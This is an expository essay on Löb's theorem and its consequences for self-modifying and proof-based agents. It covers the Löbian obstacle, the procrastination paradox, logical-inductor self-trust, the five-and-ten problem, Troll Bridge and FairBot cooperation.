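Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G holds if and only if PA does not prove it. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that holds if and only if PA *does* prove it. Löb showed that it does, because whenever PA proves "□φ → φ" (if φ is provable, then φ), PA also proves φ.

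His argument resembles a mock proof that Santa Claus exists, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses as an introduction. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic expresses truth for all arithmetical sentences. A formula can express "is provable", however, and replacing "is true" with "is provable" in S turns the argument into a correct proof.

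It relies on three facts about provability in PA.

- **Fact 1.** If PA proves φ, PA also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- **Fact 2.** PA proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ. Someone with a proof of each can put one after the other and add χ as the last line.
- **Fact 3.** PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is Fact 1 carried out inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail.

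Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ is equivalent to the statement "if PA proves ψ, then φ."

1. PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. PA proves □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Step 1 has a proof, so by Fact 1 PA can prove that it has one.
3. PA proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By Fact 2, anyone with a proof of ψ could combine it with the proof of step 1.
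4. PA proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies Fact 2 again, to the conditional inside the last box.
5. PA proves □ψ → □□ψ, by Fact 3.
6. PA proves □ψ → □φ, from steps 4 and 5. So if ψ is provable, φ is provable too.
7. PA proves □φ → φ. This is the assumption, and the proof uses it only here.
8. PA proves □ψ → φ, from steps 6 and 7.
9. PA proves ψ, because ψ is equivalent to the sentence in step 8.
10. PA proves □ψ, by Fact 1.
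11. PA proves φ, from steps 8 and 10.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. PA can refute 0 = 1, so for PA the consistency statement "not □(0 = 1)" is equivalent to "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1". If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when PA already proves φ, in which case the conditional isn't needed to establish φ. This limit applies even though nearly everyone believes that PA is sound, which would make the conditional true for every φ.

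### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), applied this to programs that build their own successors. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Their simplest model ran into Löb's theorem, and the difficulty became known as the Löbian obstacle.

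Suppose a program manages a company's archive. It runs command a only after proving S(a) in PA, where S(a) means "command a leaves the archive intact". The program could install a faster version of itself that follows the same rule, but first it tries to prove that the archive will stay intact.

1. The new version will run a only if it has found a proof of S(a). So if it runs a, then □S(a).
2. For every command a, if □S(a), then S(a).
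3. So the archive survives whatever the new version runs.

Step 1 is easy to prove from the new version's code, but step 2 is a problem. If a is a command that wipes the archive and PA can refute S(a), then "if □S(a), then S(a)" amounts to "PA has no proof of S(a)". A system is consistent if there is any sentence it can't prove, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. So to rule out a proof that the wipe is harmless, the old version would have to prove that PA is consistent.

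By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional for a safe command a only if it also proves S(a), the statement that a is safe. The eleven steps above turn a proof of the conditional into a proof of S(a), so the old version could have proved the command safe itself, without delegating.

The new version in this example has exactly the same axioms and the same rule as the old one. The argument therefore applies just as well to the old version's own conduct tomorrow, as the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* observes. By its own standard, the program can't justify leaving itself switched on. (Löb's theorem also produces misleading proofs about an agent's own actions, a separate problem that the next section takes up.)

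The obstacle arises when the old version must approve the new version's decisions before seeing their proofs. If the new version supplies a finished proof of S(a), the old version can check it and conclude S(a) without assuming that everything provable is true. But the old version then has to check every decision, and a successor that works a thousand times faster would spend most of its time waiting for approval.

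An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot predict every command the successor will choose and prove those commands safe beforehand. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would play as well as that player. The agent therefore has to rely on general facts about how its successor decides. Fallenstein and Soares named this kind of reasoning in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) and treated its reliability as a safety question, because an agent that can improve itself may soon be far more intelligent than the version that approved the first change. Their work clarified the requirement but did not meet it, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed Vingean reflection as a major open problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

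### Successors with weaker axioms

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic (PA). Level 1 adds to PA, for every sentence φ, an axiom stating that if PA proves φ, then φ. Level 2 adds the same kind of axioms about level 1, and so on. If PA is sound, so is every level.

A program at level 10 can therefore approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8. After ten replacements, the program has only plain PA. A program that starts at level 365 and replaces itself every day runs out of levels in a year. The later versions may have much better hardware, but they have lost axioms, and losing axioms can turn a short proof into an impossibly long one.

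Starting above all the numbered levels still allows only finitely many replacements. A system that combines the axioms of every numbered level can approve a successor at any of them, even level one million, but it has to pick a particular level, and that choice fixes the number of replacements that can follow. Logicians can extend the series of levels much further, but any path down through them still ends after finitely many steps.

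Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried an infinite series of systems, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. All of them extend PA, and each proves that the next is sound, so every version of a program can approve a successor. These systems are consistent, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are unsound, which means they prove some false statements.

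A consistent system can be unsound. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is unsound but consistent. If adding the axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that in any endless series of systems where each proves the soundness of the next, all of the systems are unsound. Yudkowsky called this the Procrastination Theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*.

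### The button that nobody presses

Suppose that somebody must press a button at least once, on any day, and that there are infinitely many days. Version 1 of a program is in charge on day 1 and reasons with T₁, version 2 takes over on day 2 with T₂, and so on. Each version follows the same rule. If it can prove that a later version will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and if it hasn't found a proof by the evening, it presses. Version 1 reasons like this:

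1. Tomorrow, version 2 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If version 2 presses it, a later version than version 1 has pressed it.
3. If version 2 leaves it alone, it must have found a proof in T₂ that a still later version will press it. T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, so a still later version really will.
4. In both cases a later version presses the button, so version 1 can leave it alone.

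If each version has enough time to find this short argument, version 2 reasons the same way about version 3, and every later version does the same about its successor. As a result, no version ever presses the button. Each version's own axioms justify its trust in the next, yet each version has proved something false.

The systems never run into a contradiction, because "someone will press it on a later day" is compatible with any finite number of days on which nobody did. As Yudkowsky describes in his note, these systems have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, someone does press the button, on a day after all the ordinary days.

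Fallenstein's note, which reports work with Paul Christiano, describes a series of sound systems, each of which proves only that the next is *consistent*. Consistency is enough for some claims. Suppose a program could check whether the archive is intact at any given step, and the next system, which extends PA, proves that a command will leave it intact at every future step. If some step failed, PA could prove that it failed, and the next system would contradict itself. So if the next system is consistent, the claim is true. The archive program could accept proofs of this kind, as well as proofs that someone will press the button within 30 days, which a program can also check. It couldn't accept a proof that someone will press the button eventually, because a consistent system may prove that even if it is false.

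Commenters on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* disagreed about whether the paradox matters. One said the mistake was a recursion without a starting point, since each version's confidence depends on a later version's and none depends on the button actually being pressed. If the number of versions is finite, the last one can't pass the task on, so it presses the button. Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning break down when agents can put something off for ever.

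According to the post, Fallenstein suggested that one way to repair the infinite case is to consider only goals where very late actions make very little difference. Suppose a press today is worth £100, and each day of delay reduces the value by a tenth. Version 1 gets £100 by pressing now and can get at most £90 by waiting, so it presses.

The reply, which one commenter traces to *Vingean Reflection*, is that people see at once that they must press the button to get it pressed, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture how people reason. This seems a fair criticism of the formal systems. But the objectors have the better case about actual machines, because a deadline or a penalty for delay removes the paradox, and most real tasks have one or the other.

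### Trust in degrees

An agent might be able to rely on high probability instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. If □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.9", then Fact 2 fails, because an agent can coherently give 0.9 to φ and 0.9 to "if φ then χ", but only 0.8 to χ. Steps 3 and 4 of the theorem's proof depend on Fact 2, so they fail too.

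If □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of exactly 1", Fact 2 holds again, but now Fact 1 can fail. Christiano and others showed this in 2013 with a reasoner that assigns coherent probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It satisfies a reflection principle: for any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner knows each of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not necessarily exactly. The difference matters for a sentence λ that is true exactly when P(λ) is below 1.

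1. Suppose P(λ) is below 1, say 0.7. The reasoner is then certain that P(λ) is below 0.8. That makes it certain of λ, so P(λ) is 1 after all, which is a contradiction.
2. So P(λ) is 1. If the reasoner were certain of this exact value, it would be certain that λ is false, another contradiction.
3. But the principle makes it certain only that P(λ) is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. It can go on believing that P(λ) falls short of 1 by less than any fraction it could name.

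The reasoner is slightly wrong about itself, and this small error keeps it consistent. A larger problem is that Christiano's proof shows such probabilities exist, but no program could calculate them, because coherent probabilities give every theorem of PA a probability of 1 from the start.

The reasoner also fails the button test. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows how this happens in a closely related setting, where each version can consult an imaginary device that reports the probabilities of what other versions will do. A version must press the button if the probability that a later version presses it is below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. Suppose the probability of a press on or after some day were below 1. The probability of a press after that day would then also be below 1, so that day's version would have to press, which is a contradiction. So for every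 day, the device gives a probability of 1 to a press on that day or later. This means no version has to press, and possibly none does.

Logical inductors achieve something similar with a program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem for them. Let m be a later day than n, chosen by a rule that isn't too slow to compute. Roughly, the theorem states that

P_n(φ, given that P_m(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

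If the reasoner supposes today that it will be more than 80% sure of φ next year, it is at least about 80% sure of φ on that supposition. This is a version of "if I prove it, it is true" for degrees of confidence. The theorem is about sequences of statements, one for each day, and the approximation improves over time.

A trader could profit if self-trust failed. Suppose a share in "the price of φ will be above 80p on day m" costs 50p today. Self-trust then requires a share in "φ, and the price of φ will be above 80p on day m" to cost at least 40p (0.8 × 50p), but suppose it costs only 30p.

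1. The trader buys one share of the longer statement for 30p and sells 0.8 of a share of the shorter one for 40p. It is 10p ahead.
2. If the price of φ on day m is 80p or less, both statements are false. The trader owes nothing and keeps the 10p.
3. If the price is above 80p, the trader owes 80p on the share it sold. But its other share is now worth as much as a share in φ, and it can sell that for more than 80p. It keeps at least 10p.

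If the mispricing came back again and again, the trader's gains would have no limit.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold of 80p with one that takes effect gradually over a small margin. A sharp threshold would make the theorem fail for sentences about the reasoner's own prices. One example is "on day m, my own price will be below 50p". Anyone who learns that this sentence's price on day m will be above 50p learns that the sentence is false, and should give it a probability of 0, however high that price is.

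This is the most useful positive result of the group, because a program can satisfy it and it avoids Löb's theorem without any drop in strength from one day to the next. A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain even that PA is consistent, so the result is not a hidden proof of soundness. Like the other theorems about logical inductors, it guarantees nothing on any particular day. It also covers only the later prices of the same algorithm, so it does not apply if the reasoner replaces itself with a different program.

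In Demski and colleagues' framework, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance to modify that version, it doesn't prefer to. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning an action for every observation it might make. They assume an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Then, for any policy that includes rewriting the agent, there is another that behaves the same way without the rewriting and earns the same reward. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

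They call this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't need to trust anyone. Trust matters for an agent that makes each decision as it comes up, and such an agent can get stuck making a worse choice. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. So it presses red, although pressing green twice would have earned more, and it would benefit from rewriting itself as an agent that presses green.

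Their second theorem excludes such cases by assumption and again shows that the agent won't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. They admit that the result depends mostly on this assumption, because the agent trusts itself only by taking for granted that its decisions are good. They describe these results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems are still a long way from being useful in practice.

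### Trust based on a record

People trust pocket calculators and accountants from experience, without a proof that either will give correct answers. Proof may therefore be the wrong standard for deciding whether a computer can trust its own future proofs.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent should hold the soundness of its reasoning as a belief, with less than complete certainty, and revise it when predictions fail. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for rearranging them, and whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules alone can't guarantee. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason without error and still be wrong about the game. Löb's theorem isn't needed to see this problem. The post compares it to David Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone gives no grounds for expecting experience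 to continue as before. An agent that believes its proof system L is sound can accept a proof in L from any source, including a successor with more computing power.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a good argument that a system's proof of its own consistency is no evidence for anyone who doubts the system. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

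One critic in the comments replied that the belief only moves the problem up a level. Let L′ be L together with the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons with L′ can trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that also holds the belief, such as a copy of itself. If the agent extends the belief to cover L′, its reasoning system asserts its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem that makes the system inconsistent. The post's author answered that the successor only has to supply proofs in L, so the agent needn't form any view of L′. The critic also asked how the proposed agent would decide differently from the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had analysed, and thought the post hadn't described an agent that would. The critic seems right on this last point, because the belief has to enter the agent's decisions either as an axiom, which brings back the first objection, or as a probability,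 which requires a theory like those in the previous part.

Assigning a probability to the soundness of a proof system L has one advantage over relying on an ordinary record of success. If an agent is 99.9% sure that L is sound and relies on a billion correctly checked proofs in L, the chance that any of their conclusions is false is still at most 0.1%, because they can be false only if L is unsound. Independent risks, however, accumulate. If each of a million changes to a program has an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%.

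A record of correct answers is also reliable evidence only about similar questions. Suppose a calculator has answered 1,000 test questions correctly. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every error rate as equally likely, puts the chance of an error on the next question at 1 in 1,002. But this assumes that the next question comes from the same source as the others. A program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can add small numbers correctly a million times, then add 1 to 2,147,483,647 and return a negative number.

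A program's successor is designed to differ from it. The successor may use another search method, take on problems that the old version could never finish, or have abilities that nobody has tested. The old version's record is evidence about a different program, and the successor has no record of its own yet. People usually handle the same problem with a new colleague by starting with small tasks and checking the work. That works as long as mistakes do little harm and the checker can still recognise them.

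The two kinds of trust can be combined if part of the system stays the same. A successor can change its search method freely, provided that it submits every proof to the same small checking program, whose track record carries over. (A later section covers how much such a checker can guarantee.) The drawbacks are that successors can't adopt stronger axioms and can act only where they have found a proof.

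## What goes wrong when an agent acts on theorems about its own actions?

An agent that acts only on correct proofs in a sound system never acts on a false theorem. It can still choose badly when the theorem is about its own action, because its choice may make the theorem true.

### The £5 note and the £10 note

Demski and Garrabrant explain the standard example, the five-and-ten problem. As in the earlier example of the two notes, an agent can take £5 or £10, but here it chooses by looking for proofs. Two short programs describe the whole situation. The universe, U, returns 5 if the agent takes the £5 and 10 if it takes the £10. The agent, A, has the text of both programs and spends a long time looking for PA proofs of sentences of this form:

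"If A takes the £5, U returns x, and if A takes the £10, U returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent proves such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the £5. Otherwise it takes the £10.

This looks safe, since the £10 note really is worth more. But let φ be the sentence "if A takes the £5, U returns 5, and if A takes the £10, U returns 0". PA can reason about φ like this:

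1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of φ. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the £5.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. The agent does not take the £10. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of φ is true too.
5. So φ is true.

These steps use only the text of the two programs, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the £5.

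Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and φ is true, but the claim about the £10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thought doesn't help, because an agent that rechecks the proof will find it correct.

Löb's theorem shows that PA has a proof of φ, so the agent takes the £5 and φ is true. At first sight, it seems equally possible that PA has no proof of φ, in which case the agent would take the £10 and φ would be false.

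PA's soundness doesn't prevent this, because soundness rules out only false theorems and φ is true. The length of the search does matter, because the proof in step 1 could be any length, and an agent that stops at a million symbols would miss a longer one. So the argument needs either an unlimited search or a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

The order of the search doesn't affect this agent's choice, because any proof with x greater than y makes it take the £5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this lopsided design is slightly unfair. They also consider an agent that acts on the first sentence of this kind that it proves, whichever note the sentence favours. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the £10, because it can easily prove that each note is worth its face value. But if it tests φ first, the five steps apply again and it takes the £5. This agent's choice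 therefore depends on the order of its search, even when the axioms and the facts about money are the same.

A self-driving car could make the same mistake. Suppose it can take a fast route, which arrives at 1 pm, or a slow one, which arrives at 2 pm. It considers arrival times of 1, 2 and 3 pm for each route, which gives nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast route I arrive at X, and if I take the slow route I arrive at Y". The car goes through these sentences in random order, searching for a proof of each that is at most a million characters long. When it first proves one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence. One time in nine, the first sentence it tries gives 3 pm for the fast route and 2 pm for the slow one. If the car proves this sentence, it takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm, so the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem a proof exists, so the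 car takes the slow route and arrives an hour later than it would have on the fast one.

The car can also make the right choice for a bad reason. If the first sentence gives 1 pm for the fast route and, wrongly, 3 pm for the slow one, the car will take the fast route after proving the sentence and never test the wrong time.

One objection is that no sensible engineer would build this car, since it could estimate a time for each route and compare the two. That is good advice, but a designer may want the car to take its own program into account. If the car turns left quickly and right slowly, for example, the best route depends on how it drives. The car then has to reason about the same program that chooses its route.

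Another objection is that Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, while the car stops searching after a million characters. The objection is fair, and the answer depends on results about bounded proofs later in this section. The wording of the search also matters. If the car looked for a proof that a sentence is *consistent* with its model of the world, it would never find one, because such a proof would also show that the model itself is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

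### Ways to block the spurious proof

A common fix is the "chicken rule", which requires the agent to take any action as soon as it proves that it won't. Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proved that the agent won't take the £10. The agent would find the proof and take the £10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof.

The chicken rule breaks step 4 of the argument. PA can no longer conclude from "PA proves φ" that the agent leaves the £10, because the rule might make the agent take it. To rule this out, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of "the agent won't take the £10". But a system that proves it has no proof of some sentence also proves its own consistency, which PA can't do.

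The chicken rule reacts only to theorems about the action itself. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. It might prove that it will picture a 5, and also that it pictures only a 10 whenever it takes the £10. Together these theorems imply that it won't take the £10. An agent with unlimited time would draw that conclusion and trigger the rule, but an agent with limited time might stop first.

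A different repair compares the lengths of proofs. Suppose the trillionth digit of π is even and someone asks what would follow if it were odd. Assuming it is odd leads to a contradiction, but perhaps only through a very long calculation, and short arguments from that assumption may still be sensible. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured, roughly, that if "A implies B" has a short proof, and "A implies not B" has only a much longer one or none, then B is what would really happen if A were true.

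Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. They barely get longer when the universe program becomes more complicated, whereas an honest calculation of the payoff does. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a precise case against the conjecture. Action 1 pays £10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and action 2 pays £5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays £10, and otherwise takes action 2. In outline, PA can argue as follows:

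1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays £10.
2. PA can check the agent's successful search, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets £10.
3. The agent gets £10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is nothing.

So PA proves that action 1 pays nothing. PA does not prove that action 1 pays £10, because that proof would make the agent take action 1 and, by the same steps, make PA inconsistent. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent really would get nothing from action 1. The agent gets only £5, even though nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, in which case action 1 would pay £10.

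Limiting the search to proofs of at most n symbols makes comparing proof lengths even more misleading. PA can then prove that action 1 pays £10, but only vacuously, by running the agent's program and showing that it takes action 2. Any such proof is longer than n symbols, while the length of the misleading proof grows only as the logarithm of n.

One proposed explanation of the counterexample is that the reasoning goes wrong when it moves from the action back to its cause. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, which implies that PA is inconsistent. That is valid logic, but someone who asks what an action would lead to wants to hold its causes fixed and follow only its effects.

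Another approach is to keep the agent from being certain of its own choice. It may know its program perfectly, but it can't be sure that its hardware will run the program correctly. Uncertainty also removes a difficulty for agents that use probabilities, because the probability of a payoff given an action is

P(payoff given action) = P(payoff and action) / P(action),

which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take the action.

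Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty is enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty can also lead the agent to associate an action it doesn't take with the wrong consequences. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then associates the right path with damaged circuits and the other harm they would do, so it keeps taking the left path even if the right one is better. Exploration would give it real experience of the right path, but with the costs and misleading evidence described earlier.

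Randomness also works poorly when the world contains copies of the agent. If each copy makes its own random errors, the agent can't learn from one copy's errors what would happen if all the copies chose differently. If the copies share their random numbers, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are.

The most direct repair is to have the agent calculate what U would return if a program that always takes the £10 replaced A, rather than what follows from the statement "A takes the £10". The answer is 10, and for a program that always takes the £5 it is 5. Neither calculation refers to the agent's own search, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

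This solves the five-and-ten problem, but someone must decide which part of the world to replace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get £2 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets £3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself that would otherwise cooperate. If each copy imagines replacing only its own program, defecting appears to pay £3 and cooperating £2, so both defect and get £1 each. If each imagines replacing both programs, defecting pays £1 and cooperating £2, so both cooperate. Replacement also causes problems with opponents that respond to an agent's reasons. An opponent might cooperate only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. When the agent imagines cooperating, it replaces itself with a program that cooperates no matter what, so the imagined opponent defects.

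Demski and Garrabrant make a more general point about this approach. A person who writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from its environment, so they can easily try different programs in the agent's place. An agent inside the world doesn't start with that separation.

### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule does best of these repairs against spurious proofs, but *Troll Bridge*, which presents results due mostly to Sam Eisenstat, shows how it can fail. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth £10, the explosion costs £10, and wading through the stream instead is worth £0.

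In the version for an agent that relies on proofs alone, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The agent proves, by an argument much like the last one, that crossing leads to an explosion, so it takes the stream. That choice is defensible, because the agent can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Its certainty about the explosion is much odder, because it ought to be unsure.

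An agent that weighs risks should do better. Suppose this one is certain of everything it can prove and follows these rules:

- If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. This is the chicken rule for probabilities.
- If it gives not crossing a probability of 0, it takes the stream.
- Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and the stream if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can reason as follows:

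1. Suppose PA proves that crossing costs £10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it expects crossing to be worse than the stream. It can't have crossed for the payoff.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost £10.

This shows that if PA proves that crossing costs £10, then crossing costs £10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing costs £10, so the agent takes the stream.

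Suppose the agent had instead put the chance of an explosion at 1%. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × £10 − 0.01 × £10 = £9.80. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so the agent would still refuse to cross even if the explosion cost a ten-thousandth of a penny. Changing the rule for ties doesn't help either, because the troll's rule can change to match.

Experience may not help. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting £10 each time, until it found the argument and stopped crossing. But a program that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs can start with a high estimate of the reward for crossing and keep crossing.

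One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. On this view, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent, so it had better not cross. The reply compares this to chess, where a player has to work out where a surprising move leads before calling it insane. A player who reasons that "only a madman would play this, and a madman would lose the rest of the game" may reject a good move just because they have never played it.

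The reply seems right about decisions. The commenter's reasoning would suit an onlooker who knows the agent's program. An onlooker who sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that something has gone wrong with its logic and expect an explosion, because the step is evidence about the agent's condition. But the agent has to work out what stepping onto the bridge would cause, and staying off would not make its logic consistent.

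*Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion, a puzzle in decision theory. Suppose a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the lesion, but giving it up doesn't remove the lesion. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence refuses to smoke, just as the agent at the bridge refuses to cross.

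Agents need the chicken rule to avoid falling for the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but agents that use it can fall for the proof in this example. The five-and-ten proofs are much more common than situations like the troll bridge. *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may simply be too hard, and that agents must remain vulnerable to it. In the comments, its author agrees that such situations are rare and puts them low on a list of practical worries. The example is mainly a test for theories of "what if".

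### Supposing what cannot happen

All these failures arise because the agent needs to know what would happen if it took an action that its program rules out. If the program takes the £5, "A takes the £10" is false in the same way as "7 is even", and PA can disprove it by tracing the program's run. "If A takes the £10, U returns 0" is then a theorem, but so are "if A takes the £10, U returns 10" and "if A takes the £10, the moon is made of cheese". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so every impossible supposition implies every statement.

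Probabilities don't solve this problem, because the formula above gives 0/0 and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain answers about a supposition that PA refutes.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take a £10 note over a £5 note and asks what would happen if they took the £5. The person may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still take the £10, so the absurd prediction does no harm. A formal agent can take the £5, know that it does, and be unable to correct its absurd prediction about the £10.

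A satisfactory account would need to do several things:

- It should give each option a definite payoff, including options that the agent can prove it won't take. A set of theorems giving the £10 note every value at once is useless for comparison.
- It should follow an action forward to its effects and not back to its causes, so that crossing a bridge isn't bad merely because it would reveal a fault in the agent's logic.
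- It should settle what else changes when the action changes. An exact copy of the agent presumably changes with it, but the value of the note doesn't. Less exact copies, and people who are good at predicting the agent, fall somewhere in between.
- An agent should be able to apply it from inside the world and with limited time, without a designer who marks out the agent beforehand.

For ordinary causes and effects, the theory of causal diagrams meets the second requirement. To work out what an intervention would do, one cuts the arrows leading into the action and keeps those leading out. The researcher who gave the counterexample about proof length notes that logic still lacks a good equivalent. Theorems have no arrows to show which facts depend on which.

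Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that "what if" questions have no correct answers because agents invent the answers. They think this wouldn't solve the puzzle, since intelligent agents do something when they compare options, and nobody has described it precisely enough to program it. The explicit "what if" repair seems good enough for most real machines, whose designers know where the machine ends and the world begins. It is least reliable when other programs can read or copy the agent, where Löb's theorem can also be useful.

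### Two programs that prove each other trustworthy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can't see each other's reasoning both defect and get £1 each. Programs that can read each other's text before choosing can do better. One such program cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies get £2 each, and neither player would gain by sending a different program. However, adding a comment to one copy, or translating it into another programming language, makes both programs defect.

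*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, introduced FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither seems able to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, asked without a hint what the two copies would do, all gave the wrong answer at first, as he had. Let φ be "both copies of FairBot cooperate".

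1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. So each copy cooperates, and φ is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves φ, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

This is the same argument as in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to a better outcome. In both cases, either outcome would have been consistent, and Löb's theorem shows that the actual outcome is the one in which the proof exists. The result depends on which action the designer has the agent take when its proof search succeeds, and a designer can easily get this wrong.

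In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect" and defects if it finds one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues prove that this program defects against every opponent once its search is long enough. That includes an opponent that always cooperates, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate. If the program finds a proof, it defects, and the sentence is then vacuously true because the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

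FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely take £3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that one of FairBot's searches fails. PA can't prove that a search through its own proofs fails without also proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes this check in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

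### How long the search has to be

FairBot as described may search forever. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks only at proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies defect against each other when k is small. One might expect them to defect even when k is large, since a proof about a search through all proofs of length k seems like it should be longer than k.

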